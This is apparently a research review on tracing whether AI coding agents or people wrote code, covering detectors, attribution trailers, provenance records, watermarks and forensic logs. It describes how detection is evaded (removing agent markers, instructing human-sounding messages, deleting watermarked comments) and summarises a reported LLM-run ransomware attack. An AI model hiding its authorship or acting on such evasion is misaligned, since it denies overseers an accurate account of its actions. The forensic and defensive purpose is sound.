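The human pull requests came from more popular repositories, so the choice of projects could explain part of the gap between agents and people. To check this, Ghaleb used only the 810 repositories that contained both human and agent pull requests, and tested on repositories absent from training. The score was still 0.81 with the title and description alone. A flag would be less reliable in a real project where agents wrote a smaller share of the pull requests.

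Some of the human labels are wrong, since 5.0% of the pull requests labelled human carry explicit agent markers. AgenTag had no access to these markers, yet 39.1% of the "human" pull requests that it rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's contained one, so it had evidently learned some real features of how agents write.

Claude Code's work remains hard to identify. It commits under the developer's own account, so the dataset's labels for it depend entirely on the marker it adds. AgenTag's F1 for Claude Code was 0.717 with markers in the text and 0.446 without them. Both figures come from pull requests whose developers had left the marker in place, and people who remove it may differ in other ways too. Someone who wants to avoid detection can also tell the agent, in a project file it reads at the start, to write plain, human-sounding messages.

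Ghaleb concludes that agents differ more in how they describe changes than in the code they write. That may be too strong. AgenTag processed only the first 4,000 characters of added code, and its code reader was not trained for the task. The SemEval results show that specially trained classifiers do much better on code. The difference also has a plausible explanation even if code is informative. Some agents can run models from several developers, so two agents may write similar code because they use the same model, while their surrounding programs instruct it to write different kinds of commit message.

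An investigator who extracts an unexplained `settings.json` but discards the commit message and pull request description probably loses most of the stylistic evidence about what wrote it. However, those texts are as easy to forge as the commit's author name.

### Frontier models as judges of authorship

The methods above all require someone to build or train a detector. An alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model who wrote a text. The literary magazine Granta was widely mocked in May 2026 for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) argues that the magazine tried this only a few months too early. The preprint, whose authors include an employee of the detector company Pangram Labs, covers prose such as reviews, stories, news and online comments, but not code.

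The researchers gave each model one text at a time and a prompt, without web access or a list of candidates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI, the same share as Pangram's own product, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. The researchers also asked each model to judge separately who had supplied the ideas and who had written the words. This distinction is useful when a person decides what to say and a model writes it.

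Models identified the source of AI text much better for some developers than for others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of texts from eight other developers. Opus 5.5 and two other strong models attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged. An investigator therefore can't conclude that Claude wrote a text just because it "reads like Claude". Identifying the exact version was even harder. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

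The AI model Fable 5.2 named the human writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published these reviews or their writers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit, and 79% in a forum about C++. When it reported a confidence of 25% or more on the study's public texts, it was right 87% of the time.

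Fable 5.2 identified writers more often when it had probably seen more of their writing in training. It was never right about ICML reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but it was right 76% of the time about those it rated as very familiar. A well-known open-source maintainer might therefore be recognisable, while a new member of a private team probably would not be. Fable 5.2 also did better with longer texts, identifying who wrote 43.3% of stories longer than 4,000 words but only 13.8% of those under 500. Commit messages are prose, but most are far shorter than 500 words.

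The evidence for code is less encouraging. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested how well general-purpose models and a simple trained classifier could tell GPT-5's code from other models' code after it had all been put into a uniform format. The classifier was right 93–96% of the time, so the code contained a usable signal, but no general-purpose model exceeded 58% without training. Most of these models were small or fast ones, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on prose rose steeply with general ability, so the largest models may do better on code, though neither study shows this. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) tested eight models as judges of code and found that a prompt's effect depends on the model, so a result with one prompt may not hold with another.

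Language models give reasons and quotations with their answers, which trained detectors usually don't. An investigator can check that a quoted phrase is in the text, but not that it determined the answer. When different models judged the same text, they largely cited the same evidence but agreed less on which part was decisive. Some reasons were also poor. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text predated language models because of a date in it. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written the words, its accuracy on who wrote the words fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it used this argument.

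The program used to query the model can also contaminate its answer. In an early run, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. Desai and colleagues therefore ran nearly all their tests directly through an API that supplied no account information. Investigators should do the same, particularly if the account holder might have written the file.

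Models can also imitate the people they recognise. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of each of 565 Reddit users and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. For 74 of the 166 users whom the model knew well and had already identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of the imitations to the target. Nobody tested whether the imitations would fool a human reader. Still, a style match alone cannot rule out that somebody used a model to imitate the person.

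### Running commentary in malware

Malware analysts often have to infer authorship from the code itself, because attackers have no reason to label it. One trait they cite is comments that explain each step of a throwaway script. The most detailed example is in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report by the cloud-security company Sysdig on what the company considers the first documented ransomware attack run entirely by a language model.

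The attacker, whom Sysdig calls JadePuffer, entered through an unpatched server running Langflow, a framework for building AI applications. From there it reached another organisation's production database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, the pieces of code the attacker sent to the machines. Many contained comments on why a step was worth taking. One introduced a list of targets as "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI stands for return on investment). Clark argues that language models annotate disposable commands like this by default, and that people don't.

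The inference is reasonable, but the report gives no count of how often human attackers leave such comments, so nobody can calculate how much the comments should shift the odds. Comments are also easy to add or remove. Standard JSON, the format of `settings.json`, does not allow them, though a script that the settings file launches could contain them.

The comments also don't show who was operating the attack. A person could have asked a chatbot for each payload and pasted it in by hand, and the comments would look the same. Sysdig's case for an autonomous agent depends more on timing. After a login failed, the attacker took 31 seconds to send a 15-line payload that corrected the cause, which is very fast for a person to read an error message and write a fix. The attacker also acted on ordinary written text that the target presented, which a simple scanning program would not have understood.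 Both findings come from observing the attack as it happened, and an analyst with only the code would have missed them.

Another clue in the payloads, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, was ambiguous. The address is a standard example from developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. It is also a working wallet with 737 transactions, so the operator could have supplied it deliberately. Clark could not decide between these explanations without seeing the agent's instructions.

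The comments are also unreliable as statements of fact. Sysdig found no evidence for one comment's claim that the attacker had already backed up the data to another server. The security company Brandefense (2026) notes that the whole account comes from a single vendor's research team and has not been independently confirmed. If that account is right, the payloads are evidence that a language model wrote them, but they don't show which model it was or who set it running.

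## The view that authorship must be recorded when the change is made

The case for recording authorship when a change is made is that it is easy to record then and may be impossible to recover later. When a coding agent edits a file, the program running the agent already has the facts an investigator may want later: the model, the session, the instructions and the lines changed. Saving them takes a few hundred bytes. A month later, the session transcript may be gone, and other people may have rewritten half the lines.

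TODO Group (2026), a network of the offices that manage open-source software inside organisations, imagines an auditor asking about an agent's bug fix several months after a maintainer merged it. Running the agent again may produce different code, so the group recommends preserving evidence about the process instead of trying to reproduce it. Git AI, which makes an open-source extension for Git, goes further and calls detecting AI code "an anti-pattern", since agents can report the lines they write. Records are also useful before anything goes wrong. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) points out that people and AI fail in different ways, so a reviewer who knows which wrote a change knows better what to look for.

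The drawback is that somebody has to set up the recording in advance, and an intruder has no reason to cooperate. Records are most useful when every authorised agent in an organisation makes them, because an unrecorded change then stands out.

The methods support different claims. An authorship marker suggests that an agent took part, and a line-level record ties particular lines to a session. A signature or attestation shows which key was used to sign a statement. A watermark indicates which model generated the text.

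### Authorship markers

An agent with its own bot account leaves the simplest marker, because its name appears as the author. Git AI's software recognises such agents from a list of known email addresses and usernames. According to its *Changelog*, a proposed addition would let it recognise the agent Kimi Code by the username `kimi-code[bot]`.

Agents that work under a developer's account usually leave a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message. The usual label is "Co-authored-by", which began as a GitHub convention. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* reserves the label for another person who contributed meaningfully.

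The main coding agents handle this trailer differently:

- **Claude Code** adds it by default and names the model, as in `Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5`. VelvetShark, a personal site updated in November 2026, gives the setting that removes it, `"attribution": false`. In older versions, DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains, users had to empty two separate settings.
- **Copilot** began adding itself silently to commits made in the editor VS Code in April 2026. Its makers reversed the change after complaints, according to Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005*, a design decision published by a software project.
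- **Cursor** started adding itself in or shortly before version 2.4.21. A user who objected in the forum thread *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?* could find no way to stop it.
- **Codex** has a setting called `commit_attribution` that holds the text of the trailer. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) shows a configuration that adds a trailer in automated jobs and leaves it blank when a developer is exploring.

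Whether an agent's commit carries a marker therefore depends on the version and settings in use when it was made. An investigator should look for these settings before drawing any conclusion from an unmarked commit. The unexplained `settings.json` might itself contain the line that turns off Claude Code's marker. A jump in marked commits may reflect a new default rather than more use of agents.

Critics of "Co-authored-by" object to its meaning as well as its unreliability. Attested Delivery argues that the trailer claims authorship, whereas a record of AI use describes a process, so the two need different labels. Its documentation uses "Assisted-by". *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, Morrison's individual draft for an internet standard, proposes three labels: "Acted-By" for the accountable party, "Executed-By" for an automated bot and "Drafted-With" for an AI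 tool. This scheme comes closer to distinguishing what generated the text, what made the change and who is responsible. But all these labels are plain text, like a "Signed-off-by" line.

### One line-level record, field by field

A marker applies to a whole commit, even if the agent wrote only three of its lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording AI contributions line by line. Cognition (2026), which makes the agent Devin, supports the format. It argues that Git dates from 2005, when developers emailed each other patches and kept them as small as possible, but that developers now have ample bandwidth and lack the context behind each change. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks put the format in its "Assess" category in April 2026 (Thoughtworks, *Agent Trace*, 2026). The specification is still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments.

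An invented record for the settings file might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "6d0c41…",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-03T22:14:09Z",
  "vcs":  { "type": "git", "revision": "4be19a…" },
  "tool": { "name": "claude-code", "version": "2.x" },
  "files": [{
    "path": ".claude/settings.json",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "…/sessions/81f2",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai",
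                       "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-8" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 3, "end_line": 14,
                   "content_hash": "murmur3:9f2e8a1b" }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The first three fields give the version of the format, a unique identifier for the record and the time the tool created it. `vcs` identifies the commit, and `tool` names the program that called the model. `files` gives the file's path and the conversations that contributed to it, with a link to each stored session.

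`contributor` can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", and for AI it can include the model's name. `ranges` lists the lines, numbered as they were in that commit. The optional `content_hash` lets a program find the same lines after they move. Cursor's examples compute this hash with murmur3, a fast function that offers no protection against forgery, so a match is weaker evidence than a SHA-256 match.

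This record identifies what generated lines 3 to 14 and which session made the change. If the transcript still exists, the link may also show whose instructions led to the change. But the format has no field for the person responsible or for a signature, and most of the informative fields are optional. A valid record can attribute lines 1 to 50 of a file to "ai" without naming a tool, model, session or commit.

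### A later edit and a squash merge

Suppose a developer now adds two lines at the top of the settings file and changes one word in what was line 10. The agent's lines are now lines 5 to 16. To find out who wrote the current line 7, an investigator runs `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line. It returns the agent's commit and the line's old number, 5, which is within the recorded range.

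The command returns the developer's commit for the current line 12. The record no longer attributes that line to the agent, although the developer changed only one word of it. The content hash for the whole range no longer matches either.

The maintainer then squashes the two commits into one, which gets a new hash. `git blame` now returns this commit for every line, but no Agent Trace record contains its hash. Cursor's specification lets implementers decide how to handle rebases (moving commits onto a different starting point) and merges. One workaround is to use an identifier that survives these operations. Jujutsu, another version-control system, gives each change a stable ID, and Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* demonstrates a record that uses it.

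Git AI's extension, called git-ai, repairs the records instead. It runs a command before and after each of the agent's edits. Anything that changed since the previous edit counts as human work, and anything that changed during the edit counts as the agent's. When the developer commits, git-ai stores the result in a Git note, a piece of text that Git files under the commit's hash without altering the commit. On a squash, it combines the old notes into a new one. For the settings file, the new note would contain something like this:

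```
.claude/settings.json
  session_81f2 5-11,13-16
```

The developer wrote line 12, so the note leaves it out. Since version 1.4.0, the notes have linked each line they cover to the message that led to it. Cunniffe explains in *Shipping Message-level Attribution* that a session could produce 10,000 lines, all of which used to point to the same enormous transcript. The transcript stays outside Git, so an investigator has to preserve it separately.

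Entire, another maker of recording software, puts the link in a trailer in the commit message. The trailer contains a 12-character ID for a "checkpoint", a stored bundle that includes the prompts, the transcript and the list of changed files. Entire chose a trailer over a note because a note is linked to the commit's hash, which changes when someone rewrites the history. Scarlett (2026), writing for the company, says the trailer survives rebases and squashes. But not every hosting site preserves it.

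| Record | Link to the commit | After a squash on the developer's machine | After a squash on the hosting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace | Commit hash or change ID in the record | Depends on the implementation | Depends on the implementation |
| git-ai | Note filed under the commit's hash | git-ai combines the notes | Older documentation says the site doesn't update the notes |
| Entire | Checkpoint ID in the commit message | The ID survives | GitLab drops the ID by default |

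Entire does not guarantee lasting attribution for individual lines. It may report that an agent wrote 146 of a commit's 200 changed lines, but its version of the blame command gives all 200 the same label, based on the commit as a whole. The "HU" (human) label means only that the commit has no AI checkpoint data. git-ai also assigns its "human" class partly by default. When several agents renamed or added editing tools, git-ai stopped detecting their edits until its makers updated it.

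An ordinary `git clone` does not fetch notes, so a copy made that way lacks git-ai's records, while the `--mirror` copy recommended earlier includes them. Recording tools can also explain unfamiliar settings. An older guide by Git AI shows its installer adding commands to `~/.claude/settings.json`, a file in the user's home folder with the same format as the unexplained one in the project. If such a file runs `git-ai checkpoint`, somebody probably installed git-ai, though an attacker could have added other commands to the same file.

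### Signatures and short-lived keys

Anyone with write access to a repository could alter an unsigned note or trace record. Signing fixes that problem, and agentdiff, an open-source tool, signs its line-level records. But people keep their signing keys for years, during which someone may steal them. Morrison adds that each hosting platform keeps its own directory of public keys, with no common way to look up who owns a key.

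Sigstore, a set of open-source signing services, avoids long-lived keys. Tenki, which sells tools for automated builds, describes how an automated job on GitHub uses it:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, which states the repository, the workflow, the commit and the type of machine.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys in memory and sends the public key and the token to a certificate authority called Fulcio.
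3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that workflow for 10 minutes.
4. The job computes the SHA-256 hash of the file it has built and writes a statement about how it built it.
5. The job signs the statement with the private key.

Sigstore's timestamp service and its public log, Rekor, let people check later when something was signed. The gitsign extension does the same for commits.

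The certificate identifies a workflow or account, which is more informative than a key with no identity attached. For an unattended agent, that can show which process made the change. It is less informative on a developer's laptop, where a person and an agent may both be able to sign under the same login.

Rewriting history is also a problem here, because a squashed commit needs a new signature. Morrison proposes signing the tree hash, which identifies the snapshot of the project's files, and says attribution would then survive rebases, cherry-picks (copying a commit to another branch) and squashes. That works if the squashed commit contains the same files as the signed one. But rebasing onto a branch with other new changes produces a different snapshot, so the old signature would no longer match.

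### What a signed statement would need to contain

An attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was made. The open framework in-toto gives attestations two main parts, a subject that identifies the artifact by its hash and a predicate that contains the claims about it. The documentation of Patchwork, a small open-source project, includes an attestation whose subject is a Git commit and whose predicate describes an agent's session.

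To name an agent, a model and a human approver, a statement would need roughly the following contents, shown here in simplified form:

```
subject        commit 4be19a…
agent          claude-code 2.x, started by job "nightly-bugs"
model          anthropic/claude-opus-4-8
instructions   SHA-256 of the task prompt and of AGENTS.md
session        SHA-256 of the transcript
approver       R. Osei, 2026-06-04 09:31 UTC
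signatures     the nightly job; R. Osei
```

With hashes of the prompt and transcript, the project can keep both texts private, and an auditor who receives the texts can still check that they are the originals. `AGENTS.md` is a common name for a file of standing instructions to agents.

The statement needs two signatures because each is evidence of something different. If only the nightly job signs, Osei's name is just text that the job wrote, and an intruder who controlled the job could have added it. Osei's own signature shows that someone with Osei's key approved this commit. Neither signature proves which model ran, because the job can record only which model it requested from the provider. Stronger proof would require the provider to sign something too.

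*Predicate Specification* (2026), a little-known draft from May, links a commit to the author, the model and the instructions, and records whether a human approved the result. It classifies authorship as "human", "ai-assisted" or "ai-autonomous".

OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that the TODO Group examined in June 2026, makes recording provenance part of an agent's work. A person describes the change in ordinary language, and OpenFab turns the description into a specification with criteria that a program can check. It then produces the code and runs the checks. If they pass, OpenFab generates a signed attestation as part of what it calls an AI bill of materials, a record of how the artifact came about. The attestation can move with the repository, so an investigator can verify it offline even after the repository has changed hosts.

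OpenFab also requires a set number of people from a larger group, such as two out of five, to approve a change before anyone merges it. This prevents a person or agent from approving its own work, and the approval serves as evidence. OpenFab keeps the agent's instructions under version control in `openfab-agent.md`, so an investigator can check what they were on a given date. The TODO Group presents the project as one example of a wider pattern and says that the scope and terminology of an AI bill of materials are still unsettled.

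Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a build job that collects the "Assisted-by" lines from commit messages and copies them into a signed attestation. The signature proves that the job found those lines, but not that they are accurate or complete, because a developer may have typed them incorrectly or left one out. The project's design therefore gives cryptographic backing only to commits that an autonomous workflow makes.

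### SLSA's source requirements

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that grades how well a project protects its software from tampering. It began with the build process. Version 1.2, published in November 2025, added a source track with four levels:

1. The project uses version control.
2. The project preserves the history of its protected branches and has evidence of how each revision came about.
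3. The hosting system continuously enforces the project's technical rules.
4. Two trusted people review every change to a protected branch.

The second level would help with an unexplained file because it requires the hosting system to produce evidence when a change is made. That evidence could show when a backdated commit arrived, which can't be determined from the commit alone. The open-source tool dfetch publishes a source provenance attestation with its source archive.

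The TODO Group warns that existing supply-chain frameworks may not capture which model took part or what instructions it had. Adding those details would still leave a gap because, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, provenance can prove where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acted as it did. An attestation for the settings file could correctly name the nightly job, the agent and the model even if a bug report planted by a stranger had prompted the change.

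### Statistical watermarks

The records described so far are separate from the text, so anyone who copies the code elsewhere can leave them behind. A statistical watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it is copied along with the text, but whoever runs the model has to add it during generation. It can be evidence of which model wrote the text, but not of which session or person was behind it.

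In a widely studied scheme known as KGW, the program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the model's vocabulary at random before each token. One part is the "green" list, and the program slightly raises the scores of the tokens on it. Someone with the key can later reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. The test is:

```
z = (G - gT) / sqrt(T g (1 - g))
```

`T` is the number of tokens examined, `G` is the number of green ones, and `g` is the share that would be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the typical size of a random fluctuation. With `g` at 0.5, a 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens by chance. If it contains 130, `z` is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

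A file with 40 tokens, 26 of them green, has the same 65% share, but its `z` is 6 divided by 3.16, or about 1.9. An investigator who flagged files with at least 26 green tokens would wrongly flag about 4 in 100 unmarked files of this length. At 65% green, a text needs about 178 tokens for `z` to reach 4. The 412-byte settings file in the earlier custody log probably has fewer.

Even 178 tokens may not be enough, because the 65% share holds only if the model had real choices. *SSG* (2026) explains that KGW works poorly on code because code is often low-entropy, meaning that the model considers only a few next tokens likely. Suppose the program multiplies the odds of green tokens by 7.4, a typical strength. If green and other tokens are equally likely, the chance of a green one rises from 50% to 88%. But if the grammar makes one token 99% likely and that token is not green, the chance of a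 green one rises only from 1% to about 7%, and picking one could break the code.

In a hypothetical 200-token file, the language dictates 160 tokens, of which about 80 will be green by chance. The model chooses the other 40 freely, and 35 of those are green. The total of 115 green tokens gives a `z` of only 2.1. If the detector could ignore the 160 dictated tokens, `z` would be 4.7.

The SWEET method applies this idea by leaving out predictable tokens, while EWD keeps them but gives them less weight. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) describes both and argues that SWEET's strict cut-off could be improved. The paper's own method uses the programming language's grammar to stop the watermark from favouring invalid tokens, such as a stray full stop.

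*SSG* changes how the program divides the vocabulary. If the only two likely tokens are both green or both not green, the watermark cannot influence the choice between them. The method therefore tries to put likely tokens in both groups, and the paper reports better detection than earlier methods with no loss of quality.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) builds on a watermarking scheme for a model that outputs only zeros and ones. Each output can be treated as a fair coin flip with some probability, and as a fixed value the rest of the time. The scheme replaces the coin flips with bits from a hidden code that looks random, so the watermark doesn't change how often the model produces any given output. A text with fewer coin flips must be longer for a detector to find the watermark. The paper extends the scheme to larger vocabularies by dividing the output into blocks, each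 with its own hidden code.

Comments give a model more freedom than code does, so they can hold much of the watermark. Deleting them weakens the watermark without affecting how the program runs. Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, found that existing code watermarks did not withstand this. Their method uses a list of cue words to find places in the code where the model has more choice, and concentrates the watermark there. They report that their watermark was easier to detect than those of three earlier methods on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A settings file, with no comments and few names the model can choose, has much less room for a watermark than a Python function.

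## The view that the process must be reconstructed from its traces

Changes to a file tend to leave traces in several places. When a coding agent writes a settings file, the agent's program adds an entry to its transcript, the operating system updates the file's modification time, and the model's provider logs the requests that led to the write. If somebody then pushes the file to GitHub, GitHub logs the push. Different organisations keep these records for different reasons, such as billing or resuming a session, and nobody arranged for them to agree. People who favour reconstruction argue that if the records do agree about a change, it most likely happened as recorded.

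Traces of the process are also harder to fake than a coding style or an authorship marker, which one person can imitate with a text editor. Faking a whole process means altering a transcript on one machine, a push log at GitHub and a usage log at the model's provider, and making the times match. Reconstruction can work even if nobody set up authorship records beforehand, because most of these logs exist for other purposes. It can also help show which session or process made the change, and sometimes whose instructions led to it, which the text of a file rarely reveals.

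Agreement between records is stronger evidence when the records are independent. OpenClaw's transcript and runtime log come from one program on one machine, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between the transcript and a log that another company keeps.

### Who holds the traces, and how long they last

No single party holds all the evidence, and some of it disappears within days.

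| Trace | Who holds it | What it can show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The account that ran the agent, or the host of a cloud agent | Prompts, replies, tool calls and their results | 30 days by default for Claude Code |
| Agent memory and schedule files | The owner of the agent's machine | What the agent carried over between sessions, and which jobs run without a new prompt | Until a person or the agent changes them |
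| Shell history | The account's home folder | Commands that a person typed | In Bash, the last 500 commands unless someone raises the limit |
| File-system details | The owner of the machine | The file's owner and modification time | Until the next change |
| Process and file-write logs | The owner of the machine | Which program and account wrote the file | The owner's choice, if anyone switched them on |
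| Network logs | Whoever runs the network | That a machine contacted a model provider, and when | The owner's choice |
| Code-host audit log | The host and the organisation's administrators | Which account pushed, and when | On GitHub, seven days for pushes and 180 for most other events |
| Usage logs | The model's provider | Requests by account, sometimes with their text | 30 days as standard for Anthropic's commercial customers |

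Claude Code stores its transcripts as plain text under `~/.claude/projects/`. It deletes them after 30 days by default, but users can change this period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. Willison (2025), for example, used it to postpone deletion by 274 years. According to Anthropic, recent versions also keep sessions that someone started or last continued in its desktop app, whatever their age, unless the user or organisation has set a limit. It is therefore worth looking for a transcript even if the file under investigation is months old.

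GitHub's push records show when a commit reached the server and which account delivered it, which the commit itself does not record. They are also among the first records to be deleted, since GitHub's *Viewing the audit logs for organizations in your enterprise account* gives a seven-day limit for Git events, which include pushing, cloning and pulling. An organisation can keep them longer by streaming the log to its own storage, as GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs* describes, but it has to start before the incident. Organisations that run GitHub on their own servers choose the retention period. GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* warns that the system permanently removes anything older, and an owner can also leave Git events out of the log.

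A model provider may keep the text of a prompt for years or not at all. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company keeps individual users' data for five years if they let it use that data to improve its models, and for 30 days if they don't. Some business customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing. An investigator may still find billing records that show how much an account used the model at a given time, but not what the prompts contained.

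Shell history is easy to misread. Bash, a common shell, usually saves typed commands when the session closes, and omits their times unless the user turns on timestamps. Agents mostly run commands through non-interactive shells, which save no history. If an unexplained commit has no matching `git commit` in the history, an agent may have made it, or a person may have clicked a button in an editor.

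Network logs have the opposite limitation, because they include agents' traffic but rarely its contents. Gruber and Hilgert summarise a study by Walker and colleagues of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for systems of several agents. The captured traffic revealed connections to OpenAI, but encryption hid the messages. A log like this can show that a conversation with a model took place at 22:14, but it can't link the conversation to any file. A complete log with no such connection would be evidence against the use of a cloud-hosted model, though a model could still have run on the machine itself.

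### What the OpenClaw study found

A list of possible traces is of limited use to an investigator who doesn't know where a particular agent stores them. Gruber and Hilgert worked out where OpenClaw stores its traces in a study first released in April 2026. They first read the program's source code to learn where it should store data. They then installed it on a Debian Linux virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and saved a disk image after each.

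A script compared successive images and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, the researchers opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed. They knew each input, so they could tell which traces it had produced. An investigator has to infer an unknown input from its traces, and can use the researchers' catalogue as a guide.

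Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. The researchers organised it around the questions that an investigator would ask:

| Question | Where to look | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent, and what could it do? | The main settings file and its backups, skill files, the session index | The full tool descriptions that the model received |
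| What did it know? | Memory files, the user profile, file contents quoted in transcripts | Edits that a person made outside the agent |
| Who communicated with it? | Transcripts, messaging settings, uploaded files | Sender details, which only some messaging services include |
| What did it do? | Tool calls and results, histories of scheduled jobs, runtime logs | Runtime logs more than a day old |
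| What caused each action? | All of these together | Reasoning that the model's provider did not return |

Each settings backup contains the time of the last change, so an investigator can estimate which settings applied on a given evening and see what changed between two versions. OpenClaw makes these backups only for its own main settings file.

OpenClaw's transcripts are the richest source because their entries link to one another. Each line is a record with its own `id` and a `parentId` that points to an earlier entry. A tool call also has its own identifier, the tool's name and the arguments the model supplied. The result repeats that identifier and adds a time, an error flag and, for some shell commands, an exit code and duration. The runtime log uses the same identifiers, so an investigator can match it to the transcript. Messages that arrive through Telegram begin with the sender's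 name, handle and account number. In a favourable case, an investigator can trace a file write to the model's stated reason for it, and then to a message from a particular Telegram account.

The label "user" in a transcript does not always mean a person. When OpenClaw's main agent delegates a task to a subagent, the subagent's transcript records the request under the role "user", although the main agent wrote it. An investigator has to check the parent session, which contains the call that started the subagent. Scheduled jobs can also start work with no message just before it, and their definitions and run histories are in separate files.

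Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started on its own, and those of indeterminate origin. This classification is more informative than "an agent wrote it" and can help explain why nobody remembers a file. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final text, without the tool calls, so a person may truthfully deny knowing about a file that their own session created.

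The model's recorded reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted. OpenClaw stores whatever the provider returns, which for leading commercial models is often a summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used, insightful. They also cite studies in which models often didn't mention the cues that had shaped their answers. A reasoning entry that mentions a user's request supports a link between the action and that request, but it can't rule out another influence.

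Folder layouts, configuration files and credential stores stayed the same from run to run, while the model's reasoning, choice of tools and memory entries varied. Investigators can therefore rely on the catalogue to show where to look, but less so to show what a given request should have left behind. The study also covered only one operating system and excluded main memory and network traffic.

### From a sequence of events to a cause

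Staeves and colleagues take a much broader view in their November 2026 catalogue, the Forensic AI Life Cycle (FALC). They compared 20 existing descriptions of how organisations build AI systems and regrouped the steps by the traces each one leaves. This gave seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. The stages have no fixed order, because an order might lead investigators to skip the later ones when they believe a crime happened early.

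Most evidence about an unexplained file comes from the use stage, which covers inputs, outputs, tool interactions, logs and billing records. Evidence from other stages can also matter: a company's policies may show whether anyone authorised an agent to change settings, and its deployment configuration may show who set up the agent's access key. The researchers recommend starting with such ordinary documents, which need no special techniques, and often treating the model itself as a last resort.

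FALC also rates how well current methods can answer each question. Established techniques can show which actions an AI system performed. Investigators can also obtain the records needed to link those actions to a user's input, but the researchers judge that analysing those records requires new techniques.

Gruber and Hilgert are more optimistic. They say investigators can often reconstruct the chain from request to action. The two positions are compatible if "chain" means a sequence of events. A transcript can show that a model received a request, read three files and a web page, and then wrote `settings.json`. Any of those five texts might have prompted the write, and their order does not show which one did. In a short session with a single clear request, the sequence may be convincing enough evidence of what prompted the write without new techniques.

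FALC has had only one test. Staeves and colleagues took 30 items from the public file on a 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars and sorted them into FALC's categories. They acknowledge that this shows the model can organise an investigation but doesn't show that its list of traces is complete. They also left out the deliberate destruction of evidence.

### How often a usable session log exists

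Transcripts are only useful if they survive and investigators can get them. Those from agents that run on GitHub's own servers can meet both conditions. GitHub displays these sessions for public projects in the Agents tab, and Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 of them from 40,565 public repositories without asking any developer to opt in. In September 2026 the tab still listed sessions from May 2025, whereas Claude Code keeps its local transcripts for only 30 days by default.

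The logs contain prompts, reasoning and 28.5 million tool calls with their arguments and results, including calls from sessions that failed. GitHub recorded the trigger for 99.9% of the sessions, such as a comment that mentioned the agent (29.5%), the assignment of an issue (18.0%) or a failed automated job (1.9%). An investigator looking into an unexplained change in one of these projects can often start from the log.

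Even these records have gaps:

- The model's name is missing for 25.3% of sessions.
- The task record does not show which agent ran. An investigator has to get that from the account attached to the automated job.
- The session record often omits the comment or instruction file that guided the agent, although the log may contain it.
- The dataset does not include commits, so anyone using it has to look for them in the tool calls or fetch them separately.
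- About 11,000 sessions, or just under 2%, appear to have empty logs (calculated from the published average number of tool calls).

The dataset's coverage is also narrow. Only 2.18% of the popular public repositories that Richards and colleagues checked had agent tasks, and GitHub's own Copilot agent ran nearly all the sessions. The dataset excludes private repositories and agents that run on a developer's computer, where a file like `.claude/settings.json` is most likely to originate.

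For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected local sessions only from developers who had installed Entire's recording tool and published the results. They obtained almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own project. The tool never published a session's log if the developer abandoned everything the agent had produced, though such a session could still have left a stray file on the developer's machine.

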